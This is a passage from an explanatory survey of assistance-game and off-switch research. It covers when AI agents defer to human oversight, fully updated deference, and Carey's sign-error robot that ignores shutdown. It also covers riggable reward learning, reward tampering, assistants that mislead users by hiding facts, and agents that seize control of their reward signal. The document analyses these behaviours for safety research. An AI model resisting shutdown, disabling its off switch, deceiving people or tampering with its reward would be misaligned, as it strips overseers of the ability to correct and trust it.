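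Caution starts to matter when Alice makes mistakes. In this example, if she errs at a fixed rate, the cautious robot is slightly less willing to defer to her. It stops asking when her error rate is above about 26%, a somewhat lower threshold than the ordinary robot's. But it then does nothing, which is much safer than booking the hotel, as the ordinary robot would.

Neth's other objection is that even a robot that values learning may not defer. Rob may mishear Alice, or she may lie about her preferences, perhaps even to herself. When Rob is 90% sure she would like the hotel, a 2% chance of a misleading answer reduces the value of deferring to 39.7, below the 40 it expects from booking at once.

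If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then choose for itself, it would lose nothing by listening, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. The theorem that free information never hurts still holds, but it no longer gives Rob a reason to accept oversight. As Neth explains, deferring gives Rob information but also takes away an option, because Rob can't book the hotel after Alice refuses.

Whether Rob defers now depends on its prior beliefs about Alice. Neth considers this a serious problem, because the off-switch game was supposed to help designers who can't write down the right objective, and writing down the right prior may be just as hard. The stakes may also be much higher than a hotel bill. Neth uses Russell's example of a machine with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that people would accept an orange sky,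 and distrusts their answers enough, it will go ahead without asking.

Neth shows that deference is not guaranteed, but not how often it would fail. Neth sees no good reason to think that failures would be rare, since people often give misleading signals about what they want. Proofs of safety therefore give useful guarantees only under strong assumptions about the machine and its access to human preferences, and these assumptions may not hold for real systems.

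A machine may also be right, by its own standard, to overrule people. *The Veto Variable* summarises a result by Milli and colleagues, who found that a robot can serve imperfectly rational people better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their instructions. But the robot needs a good model of those preferences, and people can't easily check whether it has one.

### A human who knows less than the machine

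Alice knows how much she would enjoy the hotel, but she may not know that it has bedbugs. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the human and the machine each know something the other doesn't.

In their file deletion game, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has some code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which kind of code it is. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code yields 0, and running it yields the following payoffs:

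| | Legacy code, for version 1.0 | Modern code, for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the person approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, with the person answering as before. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which Garber and colleagues show is the best possible. The assistant doesn't ask about legacy code even though the person is perfectly rational and asking is free. If asked, the person would refuse legacy code in exactly the case where it works, because they can't rule out that the code is modern and would crash the computer.

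Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always defer if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't know, and that it never needs to defer if the person knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't. However, giving the person more information, or the assistant less, doesn't always make the assistant defer more.

In a variation of the game, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

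| | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks. The person approves only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. If the person can see the whole number, the best assistant runs type A at once and asks only about type B. The person knows that any question is about type B, and can safely approve it on versions 1.1 and 2.0. This raises the expected payoff to 4/3. If the assistant still asked about everything when the person could see the whole number, the expected payoff would be 7/6.

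Giving the assistant less information can have the same effect. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. Its fixes always help a novice, but they help an expert only if there are many bugs. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it acts alone only when there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases, because the average benefit outweighs the occasional harm to an expert. The expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3, and the assistant asks less often.

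In the file deletion game, if the assistant could tell the person which kind of code it has, the person could make every decision correctly, for an expected payoff of 2. But partial communication can reduce deference. In one example, the assistant might observe any of three things. It always asks the person when it cannot send messages, and also when it has three different messages to choose from. When it has only two, the probabilities in the example can be set so that it asks arbitrarily rarely.

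Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also note that the best joint plan maximises only the payoff in the model, which may leave out some of what people care about. A person might reasonably accept an expected payoff of 1 instead of 7/4 to keep a veto over every action.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a failure that comes from how people interpret a question. A warehouse robot is about to quickly grab an item from a high shelf. This is worth 430 to its operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is failing. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing, but the operator knows only that there is a 30% chance of this. Her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't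 change her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the shelf will probably collapse.

The failure disappears if the operator understands that the robot asks only when something is wrong. She then treats the question as a warning and stops the robot. Tong also shows that she can learn this over repeated rounds, either from accidents or from the robot's pattern of questions. Unlike in the off-switch game, the robot in this model cannot cancel the action itself, which makes the failure more likely. Still, the operator's veto is of little use if she doesn't know when to use it.

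### When a refusal would change the machine's mind

Whether the problem is cost, error or private knowledge, the machine's decision comes down to what it would believe after a refusal. Suppose it would go ahead if it couldn't ask. Asking changes the outcome only if the human refuses, so the value of deferring minus the value of acting is

$$-\,P(\text{refusal})\;\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{refusal}] \;-\; c$$

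If asking is free, the machine should defer exactly when a refusal would convince it that the action is harmful on average. With Rob's original belief and an error rate of 20%, a refusal lowers the expected value of booking from 10 to −6.4, so Rob would agree not to book. When Rob is 90% confident and the error rate is 2%, booking is still worth about 2.8 after a refusal. Rob would think Alice was probably mistaken, so it has no reason to let her decide. In the file deletion game, the assistant would conclude from a refusal that the legacy code works.

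An agent that values information will accept oversight when it expects to agree with the human's decision after hearing it, and when it expects to avoid enough harm to make asking worthwhile. When it expects to disagree, it may still ask for people's views, but it will treat them only as advice. This is a weakness in relying on the off-switch argument for safety, because people most need a veto when a machine is confident and wrong.

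Designers can make agreement more likely by having the machine explain what it knows and by asking people questions they can answer reliably. But they can't rely on the machine staying uncertain, because a refusal might no longer change the mind of a machine that had learned all it could about people's preferences. This problem is known as fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, use that source to learn about the human's preferences, and then decide for itself.

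## How learning about people can end or distort their oversight

A machine may resist being switched off even before it has learned all it can about people's preferences. It may also learn in ways that people would object to, or change what it learns.

### Fully updated deference

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem of fully updated deference, an objection to assistance games from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a machine has three equally likely theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, but it still can't tell which of the other two theories is right.

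If the right product is worth 1 and any other product is worth 0, making red paperclips, yellow staples or half of each is worth 0.5 on average. If the machine lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want themselves and achieve some value $v$, so shutdown is better than guessing if $v$ is above 0.5. With a million equally likely theories instead of two, a guess would be worth only a millionth and even very clumsy people would do better, so enough uncertainty seems to guarantee that the machine will defer to people.

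But the machine can also keep the programmer away from the switch, find out what people want by asking or watching them, and then make it. If learning costs $c$, this is worth $1-c$, which is better than shutdown whenever

$$c < 1 - v$$

For example, if people would achieve 0.6 on their own and learning lowers the machine's payoff by 0.1, resisting shutdown is worth 0.9. The number of theories matters here only if it increases that loss. Making the machine more uncertain lowers the value of guessing, but it doesn't make shutdown better than learning.

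In general terms, Yudkowsky's argument has six steps:

1. The machine believes that people's behaviour is good evidence about its true objective.
2. An attempt to switch it off is therefore evidence that its current plan is wrong.
3. It can respond to this evidence by changing its plan, without switching off.
4. It can gather the rest of the evidence more easily while it is running.
5. Once it has that evidence, it expects to serve the objective better than people would without it.
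6. It can foresee all this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

Making the machine believe that people's behaviour reveals very little about the objective might block the fourth step, but it would also leave the machine with little reason to think that people would pursue the objective well after switching it off. Deference depends on people's behaviour tracking the objective, which is also what lets the machine learn the objective by watching them.

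The robot in the off-switch game cannot resist in this way because it can only act, wait for a decision or switch itself off. According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell replied that "keep observing" can be the action the robot proposes. The robot would still let people refuse unless it was certain that observing was harmless. Observing might, for example, use scarce resources or block a railway line. Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop exploring while it is still uncertain. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts, and it can foresee reaching that point.

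### Whether resistance matters if the machine is right

A defender of assistance games can accept this argument but deny that it describes a failure. In the paperclip example, the machine assigns zero probability to what people really want. If its list of possible objectives included the true one and it learned properly, it would resist shutdown only when shutdown would be worse for people by their own standard. If it were wrong about that, the fault would lie in its prior or its reasoning, and such faults threaten almost every approach to AI safety.

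This diagnosis is fair, but accepting it means giving up the main reason for wanting an off switch. Designers want a machine to accept correction because they expect to make mistakes in its objective. If it accepts correction only when its prior is sound and it interprets people correctly, its deference can't protect anyone from a mistake in the prior. A defender can still hope that machines will have much to learn for a long time, or that the science of human preferences will improve as fast as the machines do.

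Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how bad the remaining error would be. Russell argues that a machine would become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had ruled out everything else. He adds that people would probably still do far better than they could alone if the machine's final objective gave them 99.9% of the value they could have had. Yudkowsky believes that every learning rule anyone can currently state would settle on something far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

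A machine has reason to defer only while it expects to learn something useful by doing so. If it is uncertain about its objective but doesn't expect to reduce that uncertainty, it acts as though the average of its possible objectives were its one fixed goal. Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, would book without asking Alice if it could learn nothing from her answer about how much she would enjoy the stay.

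An agent can expect to gain only a limited amount of information about a fixed objective, which is also why Mentee consults its mentor less and less often. This is useful when an agent is meant to learn to work without help, but it is a drawback if people also rely on the consultations to keep control. People's wishes change, which gives the agent something new to learn unless it can predict or cause the changes.

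### A wrong sign in the reward model

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studied how a small programming error affects a machine that is supposed to learn from people. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$. Here $\theta$ represents the human's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human, who alone knows $\theta$, recommends an action. The machine has the correct formula with probability 0.9, and otherwise a sign error gives it $2 + 52\theta$.

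Under the wrong formula, the risky action seems to be worth either 2 or 54, so the machine takes it whatever the human recommends. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games. The average result is −1.05, even if the human always gives the right advice and the machine follows it whenever it has the correct formula.

Carey then lets a person order a shutdown just before the risky action takes effect. The faulty machine ignores the order. It is still unsure about $\theta$, as an assistance game requires, but under its formula no value of $\theta$ makes stopping the best choice. It can only interpret the order as one of the rare mistakes it expects people to make.

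If designers hard-code the machine to obey shutdown orders, the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the machine doesn't take it. The average result rises to 0.9. But if the faulty machine can find a route to the risky action that bypasses the button, the losses return.

Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a machine with the correct formula will shut itself down instead of working. If the reward only matches what the machine expects to get by continuing, it will avoid the button for any small benefit. For example, it might find a use for the button's parts.

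A trial period may not reveal the error either. Milli and colleagues had proposed that a machine should obey for a while, check whether its model predicts people's orders, and keep obeying if it doesn't. Carey imagines a machine that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. The human always orders the good action, so the machine predicts every order correctly and passes the test. From then on, it always performs the bad action.

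Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small module that programmers can verify separately and that the machine has no incentive to remove. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes some progress on this in a one-round game where the assistant can disable its off switch. It defines a test of whether an order to switch off would leave the assistant off, and proves that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility in that game. Such designs no longer rely on the machine's uncertainty to make it value the switch.

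### Choosing whom to ask

So far, the objective has been a fixed fact that the machine could discover but not change. Many learning systems instead define the objective as whatever the learning process produces. The machine can then affect its own objective by choosing how to learn.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. If the parent says "banker", the child earns a reward of 10 for pursuing that career. If the parent says "doctor", the reward is only 1, because success as a doctor is harder. The child asks one parent and accepts the answer. How much the choice of parent matters depends on what the child expects each parent to say.

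| What the child expects | What choosing a parent can change | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | The answer in a particular case, but not the average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The career | Riggable |

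A process is unriggable if the agent cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. If $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and $P(R\mid h)$ is the probability that the process assigns to reward function $R$ after that history, then

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. The same must hold from any point partway through. If the agent can change this average, the process is riggable.

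A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, so that learning it is ordinary Bayesian updating:

$$P(R\mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Here $\mu$ is a possible world, and $P(R\mid\mu)$ does not depend on what the agent does. When the parents answer independently, no such probability exists. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", asking the mother makes banking certainly right and asking the father makes it certainly wrong.

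A child who can rig the process will accept a guaranteed loss to rig it. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because a banker's reward of 10 minus the penalty is 9, while a doctor's reward is only 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by the standards of either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to this kind of loss, and that every riggable process would if its reward functions were suitably relabelled.

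Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward, so that it earns it if the other side wins. Whichever it chooses, the agent is equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

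### Pointless questions and questions never asked

Armstrong and colleagues built the career example as a small grid. The father is one step from the agent's starting point, and the mother is two steps away in the other direction. Money worth 10 to a banker lies on one side, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lies on the other. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent adopts the career named by the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it gives each career equal weight.

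They compared it with a "counterfactual" agent, whose objective is whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. The table shows the reward each agent gets when the mother's answer is the correct standard.

| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent does | Ordinary agent's reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
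| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but banking becomes its objective only once it hears her say it. The counterfactual agent pursues the money without waiting for her answer.

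In the second, more worrying case, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids asking them for that reason. As long as it hasn't asked, half of its objective still rewards money, so it calculates that taking the money is worth 4.9. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that getting information doesn't change how much each action is worth, but here hearing the answer changes the agent's reward function.

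The counterfactual method can make any such process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody will write and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write that function itself. If it is instead told to maximise what people would have written if they had never turned the agent on, forging a message doesn't help, because the forgery is no evidence of what they would have written.

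The designer still has to define the imagined situation precisely, including what counts as a parent and as asking. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Protecting the process from the agent can therefore make it harder for people to correct. A counterfactual agent might reasonably ignore a correction that people would not have made in the imagined history, even if they made it because they had found a serious mistake.

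### A motive to interrogate

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares several robot designs in a grid containing rocks, diamonds and a user. The user wants diamonds, but the robot's initial reward function rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and the robot can also change it by standing on certain squares. A robot that maximises whatever reward it receives turns on the reward for both objects and collects both. A robot that tries to preserve its present reward function avoids the user and collects rocks. If a robot treats the user's wishes as a fact it doesn't yet know and trusts the user's correction, it visits the user as soon as it can and then collects diamonds.

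This last robot gains nothing by making the user ask for rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, its only reason to influence what the user tells it is to make that evidence more informative. As with the recommender system, an agent with no incentive to control something can still have an incentive to learn about it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the robot might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about the user's preferences.

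The robot might also misread the answers. It never observes the true reward directly, so it can't learn from experience how people's statements relate to their wishes, and the designer has to supply that link. Designers often assume that people mostly act in their own interests, with some random mistakes. This doesn't describe somebody answering under pressure, so the robot could force an answer out of a person and then treat it as sincere. With the counterfactual method, the designer doesn't have to specify this link if the agent can learn how people would have responded in the imagined situation.

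### Hiding facts to learn preferences

An assistant can also learn by controlling what a person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that share the human's goals perfectly and so have no selfish motive to mislead anyone. In the paper, an action interferes with observations if it gives the person less information about the world than another action with the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward.

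In one example, a person chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether a CPU is made by AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference. Today's computers are both CPU machines, one from AMD and one from Intel, and picking the maker she prefers is worth 1. The assistant will later choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her, and the right choice will be worth 10.

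If the assistant shows her the truth, she picks her favourite maker. The assistant then has to guess her more important preference, whether she prefers GPUs, so the total is 1 + 5 = 6 on average. If it makes one of the computers look like a GPU machine, her choice reveals that preference. She gets her favourite maker only half the time, but the later choice is certain to be right, so the total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 on average. These figures assume that her preferences are independent and each possibility is equally likely.

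The assistant could ask her. If answering reduces the reward by $c$, asking is worth $11 - c$, so the deception is better only if $c$ is more than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant has no need to interfere if the two can communicate freely in both directions, but they point out that questions become a burden when the assistant has many decisions to make. An assistant that tries hard to avoid bothering people may therefore have more reason to mislead them. The calculation also leaves out any objection she might have to being misled. A designer who wants the assistant to respect such an objection has to include it in the reward.

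Interference can also give a person useful information. Suppose someone asks for a list of a program's available versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the rest of the software. If the assistant can't send messages, it does best by removing the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal hides a fact about what is available, but a person who knows the assistant's policy can learn more from the filtered list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. But in the computer example, such a pair requires the person to use a code, such as picking the first computer to mean "I prefer GPUs", instead of picking the one she likes.

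An assistant may also hide details because people make mistakes. In one example, a command has two settings, one of which is better by either 1 or 7. The person chooses less carefully when less is at stake. A full manual gives the exact difference, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. The person earns 3.86 on average with the manual. With the summary, every choice appears to have 4 at stake, the average of 1 and 7, and the person's average earnings rise to 3.93.

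Emmons and colleagues simulated a similar trade-off in which a person chose among five products and an assistant could hide some of them. Both had some information about the products. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which left the decision to the assistant. When the person was more rational, hiding too many products wasted the person's information. The assistant had no reason to hide products if it had no private information, and more reason to hide them as its private information increased. These results come from one simple game, but they suggest that a well-informed assistant could gradually take over decisions that people appear to be making.

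### When a reward could mean two things

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent learning from rewards can't tell from ordinary data what those rewards depend on. Suppose a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent could explain its rewards by the state of the world or by what the camera sees.

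As long as the camera has a clear view of the box, both explanations predict the same rewards, so under Bayes' rule their relative probabilities stay the same however much data the agent collects. To find out which is right, the agent has to create a situation where their predictions differ, for example by holding a card with the number 1 in front of the camera.

A simple calculation shows when this experiment would be worthwhile. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step by doing its job, and testing the card takes one step away from work. If rewards depend on the world, the agent earns nothing during the test and then returns to its job. If they depend on the camera, it earns 1 immediately and can leave the card there forever. With a discount of $\gamma$, the agent should run the test if the probability it gives to the camera explanation is greater than

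$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}$$

This threshold is about 9% with a discount of 0.9, about 1% with 0.99, and about 0.1% with 0.999. An agent that cares more about the future will therefore find the camera explanation worth testing at a lower probability.

The test will favour the camera, because the agent does receive the number that the camera reads. People might respond by taking reward away whenever they catch the agent using a card. But the agent can interpret that as more evidence that reward depends on the signal, and as a reason to stop people from interfering with the signal. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people.

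The same problem can arise when an agent learns from people's choices instead of rewards. An agent in an assistance game might confuse what a person chose with what its sensors recorded the person choosing. Cohen and colleagues are concerned about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions, as well as learning from rewards.

Their argument depends on six assumptions:

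- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for how its environment works.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias against the explanation that reward depends on the signal.
- Testing the two explanations costs little, whichever is true.
- An agent with many possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
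- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The last two assumptions make the conclusion dangerous for people. According to an explanation published by The Decoder, the agent would not stop at putting a card in front of a camera, because it could always use more energy to reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person would damage the camera. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* adds that the agent could leave people without enough energy to grow food. Like Bostrom's paperclip counter, the agent would add protection only as long as the benefit exceeded the risk, so an agent that expected to lose a fight with people might do better to leave them alone.

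### Objections to the reward argument

Some agents would probably not take the camera explanation seriously. If an agent has only seen chessboards, "winning brings reward" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a computer, its memory and the room it stands in. An agent that works in the physical world is less protected, because it already has to model computers and cameras.

Designers could also give the agent less reason to run the test above. An agent that cares only about the current step should run it only if it considers the camera explanation more likely than not. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid the test because it might have terrible consequences that the agent has never seen. Both designs make the agent less useful, since many valuable tasks require long-term planning or trying something new.

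A more basic objection is that training an agent with rewards doesn't necessarily make it want rewards. A monk may correctly predict that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because taking it would replace the monk's present goals with a desire for the drug. An agent could likewise understand how its reward works without wanting to test or control it.

Defenders of the argument reply that an agent can do some tasks well only by deliberately pursuing reward. An agent given 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what produces a high score and then do it. Once it has learned this strategy, it might use it elsewhere. This reply is convincing for the games, but it doesn't show that the agent would want reward in every other situation. A person who tries hard to win a game may have no interest in hacking the scoreboard.

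Even an agent that doesn't care about reward may want to control it. If rewards are changing its goals, it can protect its present goals by controlling which rewards it receives. The monk has a reason to avoid the drug and to stop anyone else from administering it.

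## How language-model agents gather information

The planners and learners in the theory calculate with explicit probabilities, but a language-model agent usually doesn't. It is a model trained to produce text and connected to tools such as a search engine or a command line, and it chooses what to look up or whom to ask by writing out its next step. Its choices may still resemble those of a planner that weighs each observation against the effort of making it. *From Search to Decision* (2026), a survey of how training shapes these choices, distinguishes between recognising uncertainty, deciding to look something up, and judging whether looking is worth the effort.

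### Battleship with questions

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) used the board game Battleship to test all three abilities. One player, the Captain, sees a partly revealed 8 × 8 board and has 40 shots to sink the hidden ships. Up to 15 times per game, the Captain can ask a question instead of shooting. The other player, the Spotter, sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs on 18 boards. Llama-4-Scout, GPT-4o and GPT-5 then played as Captain on the same boards, always with GPT-5 as Spotter.

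To measure how informative a question is, the researchers translate it into a short Python program and run it on a sample of boards that fit what the Captain has seen. The weighted share of boards that return "yes" is $p$. The Spotter gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, which they set at 0.1. The expected information gain is

$$\text{EIG} = H_b\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p\big) - H_b(\varepsilon)$$

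where $H_b(x)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $x$. The first term is the Captain's uncertainty about the answer it will hear, and the second is the part caused by the Spotter's mistakes. A question with even odds of a "yes" yields 0.531 bits, the most possible with this Spotter. If only a tenth of the boards would give a "yes", the question yields 0.211 bits. After the answer, boards that agree with it have their weight multiplied by 0.9 and the others by 0.1, so one wrong answer can't eliminate the real board.

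Grand and colleagues then added three explicit rules to the language models:

- Of up to ten questions the model proposes, ask the one with the highest expected information gain.
- Shoot at the tile most likely to contain a ship, according to the weighted boards.
- Ask a question only if the chance of a hit on the next turn, multiplied by 0.95, would be higher than the chance of a hit now.

The third rule calculates the value of information one step ahead. If the best shot has a 40% chance of hitting now and would have a 55% chance on average after a question is answered, the Captain should ask, because 0.95 × 0.55 is about 0.52, which is more than 0.40.

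The table shows each Captain's average score, which combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found. A perfect score is 1.

| Captain | Language model alone | With all three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | Not tested, because of the expense |

With the rules, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%. Its win rate against GPT-5 rose from 0% to 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's running cost. A Captain wins by sinking all the ships in fewer shots than another Captain took on the same board, so the two did not play each other directly.

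The first rule raised the information gain by up to 0.227 bits per question and nearly eliminated questions that could give the Captain no new information, which had made up 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's. But better questions alone raised the two models' scores by less than 0.03. Grand and colleagues suggest that the weaker models couldn't turn the answers into better shots. This is a practical example of the gap between information gain and the value of information, since even a relevant answer has little value to an agent that can't use it.

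GPT-5 and the human players asked about eight questions per game and saved some for later. The two weaker models asked 14 or 15, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all of its questions at the start. The explicit rules for questions and shots did not significantly improve GPT-5's play, so the model may already have been doing something similar.

The rules for questions and moves also worked in the game *Guess Who?*, raising Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 30% to 72% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%. Both games make the Bayesian calculation unusually easy because a program can generate every kind of hidden state the agent might face, and nobody has such a program for the contents of a company's files or the wishes of its staff.

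### Choosing experiments under a budget

Research agents face a harder version of the Captain's problem, because experiments differ in cost as well as in what they reveal. Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Informative Actions*, gave two models 30 invented research problems. In each, a neural network with six added components performs better than before, and the agent has to find out why. It can propose an experiment that removes some of the components and repeats each test between 2 and 12 times, which allows 693 designs. Removing $a$ components with $n$ repeats costs

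$$C = 1 + 0.6\,a + 0.35\,n$$

and the budget is 4, 6 or 8. Removing two components with four repeats costs 3.6, which fits every budget, but removing all six with nine repeats costs 7.75. The score is the information gain per unit of cost, as a percentage of the best affordable design's.

DeepSeek's model averaged 76% and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 57%. Of their 720 complete designs, 715 were valid and within the budget, but the models missed a good part of the information they could have gained for each unit of budget they used. More reasoning didn't clearly help, as DeepSeek scored 77% with low reasoning effort and 74% with the maximum.

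Arxidin and colleagues emphasise a different comparison. When they asked only for the name of an action, both models got the same score, 13%, because a fixed program filled in the rest of the design. The comparison therefore mostly shows that a vague instruction leaves the important choices to whoever carries it out.

An agent can also score high without choosing the most useful experiment. A small, cheap test can have the best ratio of information to cost but leave the question open, while a larger test within the budget might settle it. Each agent chose only one experiment, so the study can't show whether the agents would plan a good sequence of experiments.

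Some designers give the choice of what to test next to a separate program. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory in which a language model plans the work and a Bayesian optimiser selects the next experimental conditions. Over 15 rounds of treating dyed wastewater, the share of light passing through the treated water rose from 82% to 99.7%.

### Knowing when to stop searching

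*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) includes a task in which an agent can pay to inspect up to 14 options before choosing one. After a few inspections, a model and a version of it with further training had identified the same leading option, worth 93.29. The original model still inspected all 14, paying 134 and losing 40.71 overall. The trained version stopped after eight, paying 27 and gaining 66.29. The original model's stated reason for continuing was to make sure it wasn't missing a better option. Its error was a poor estimate of what another inspection was worth, which is different from curiosity about the options themselves. This is one pair of runs chosen as an illustration, but larger studies find the same mistake.

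In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions had answers, and half, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, did not. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it reduced how often the models declined to answer the unanswerable ones, from 54.7% to 47.7%. When the researchers varied how many searches o4-mini could make, its accuracy peaked at about seven searches, while the computation used per correct response kept rising.

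The drop on unanswerable questions comes from the information itself, separate from the resources used to get it. Good's theorem rules out such a loss for an agent that interprets its evidence correctly. A model that finds pages related to an unanswerable question may treat them as support for an answer, much as the agent in the tiger problem can lose by trusting worthless reports.

Training may cause some of this over-searching. *SAAS* (2026) tracked a model during training with a reward that depended only on its final answer. Searching often improved the answer, and the reward did not distinguish necessary searches from unnecessary ones, so the model came to search by default. By the end of training, a measure of redundant continued searching had reached about 50%.

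Other agents stop too soon. *HALT* (2026) reports that a seven-billion-parameter search agent stopped too early on 51%, 64% and 79% of the questions in three datasets. According to *DoGBench* (2026), an earlier study, SeekBench, found that search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of their runs. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tended to accept the first explanation that looked defensible, until the researchers added an external program that could block it from finishing. Whether current agents search too much or too little therefore depends on the model, its training and the task.

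Language-model agents may be weakest at judging their own uncertainty. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize. The agent can check boxes before making its final choice, but each check multiplies the eventual reward by a discount factor. With two boxes, one check always locates the prize, so if the factor is 0.8, checking yields 80% of the full reward. An agent should therefore check if it is 70% sure which box holds the prize, but choose at once if it is 90% sure. When told the probabilities, even the small model Qwen3-8B could follow the paper's rule for when to stop checking.

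In realistic tasks, agents have to estimate probabilities themselves. On a set of factual questions, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy averaged 62 percentage points, and a correction learned from other questions reduced it to 3. Ding and colleagues found that agents made better trade-offs when they received corrected estimates. Agents trained on the task's reward alone did not learn to do this.

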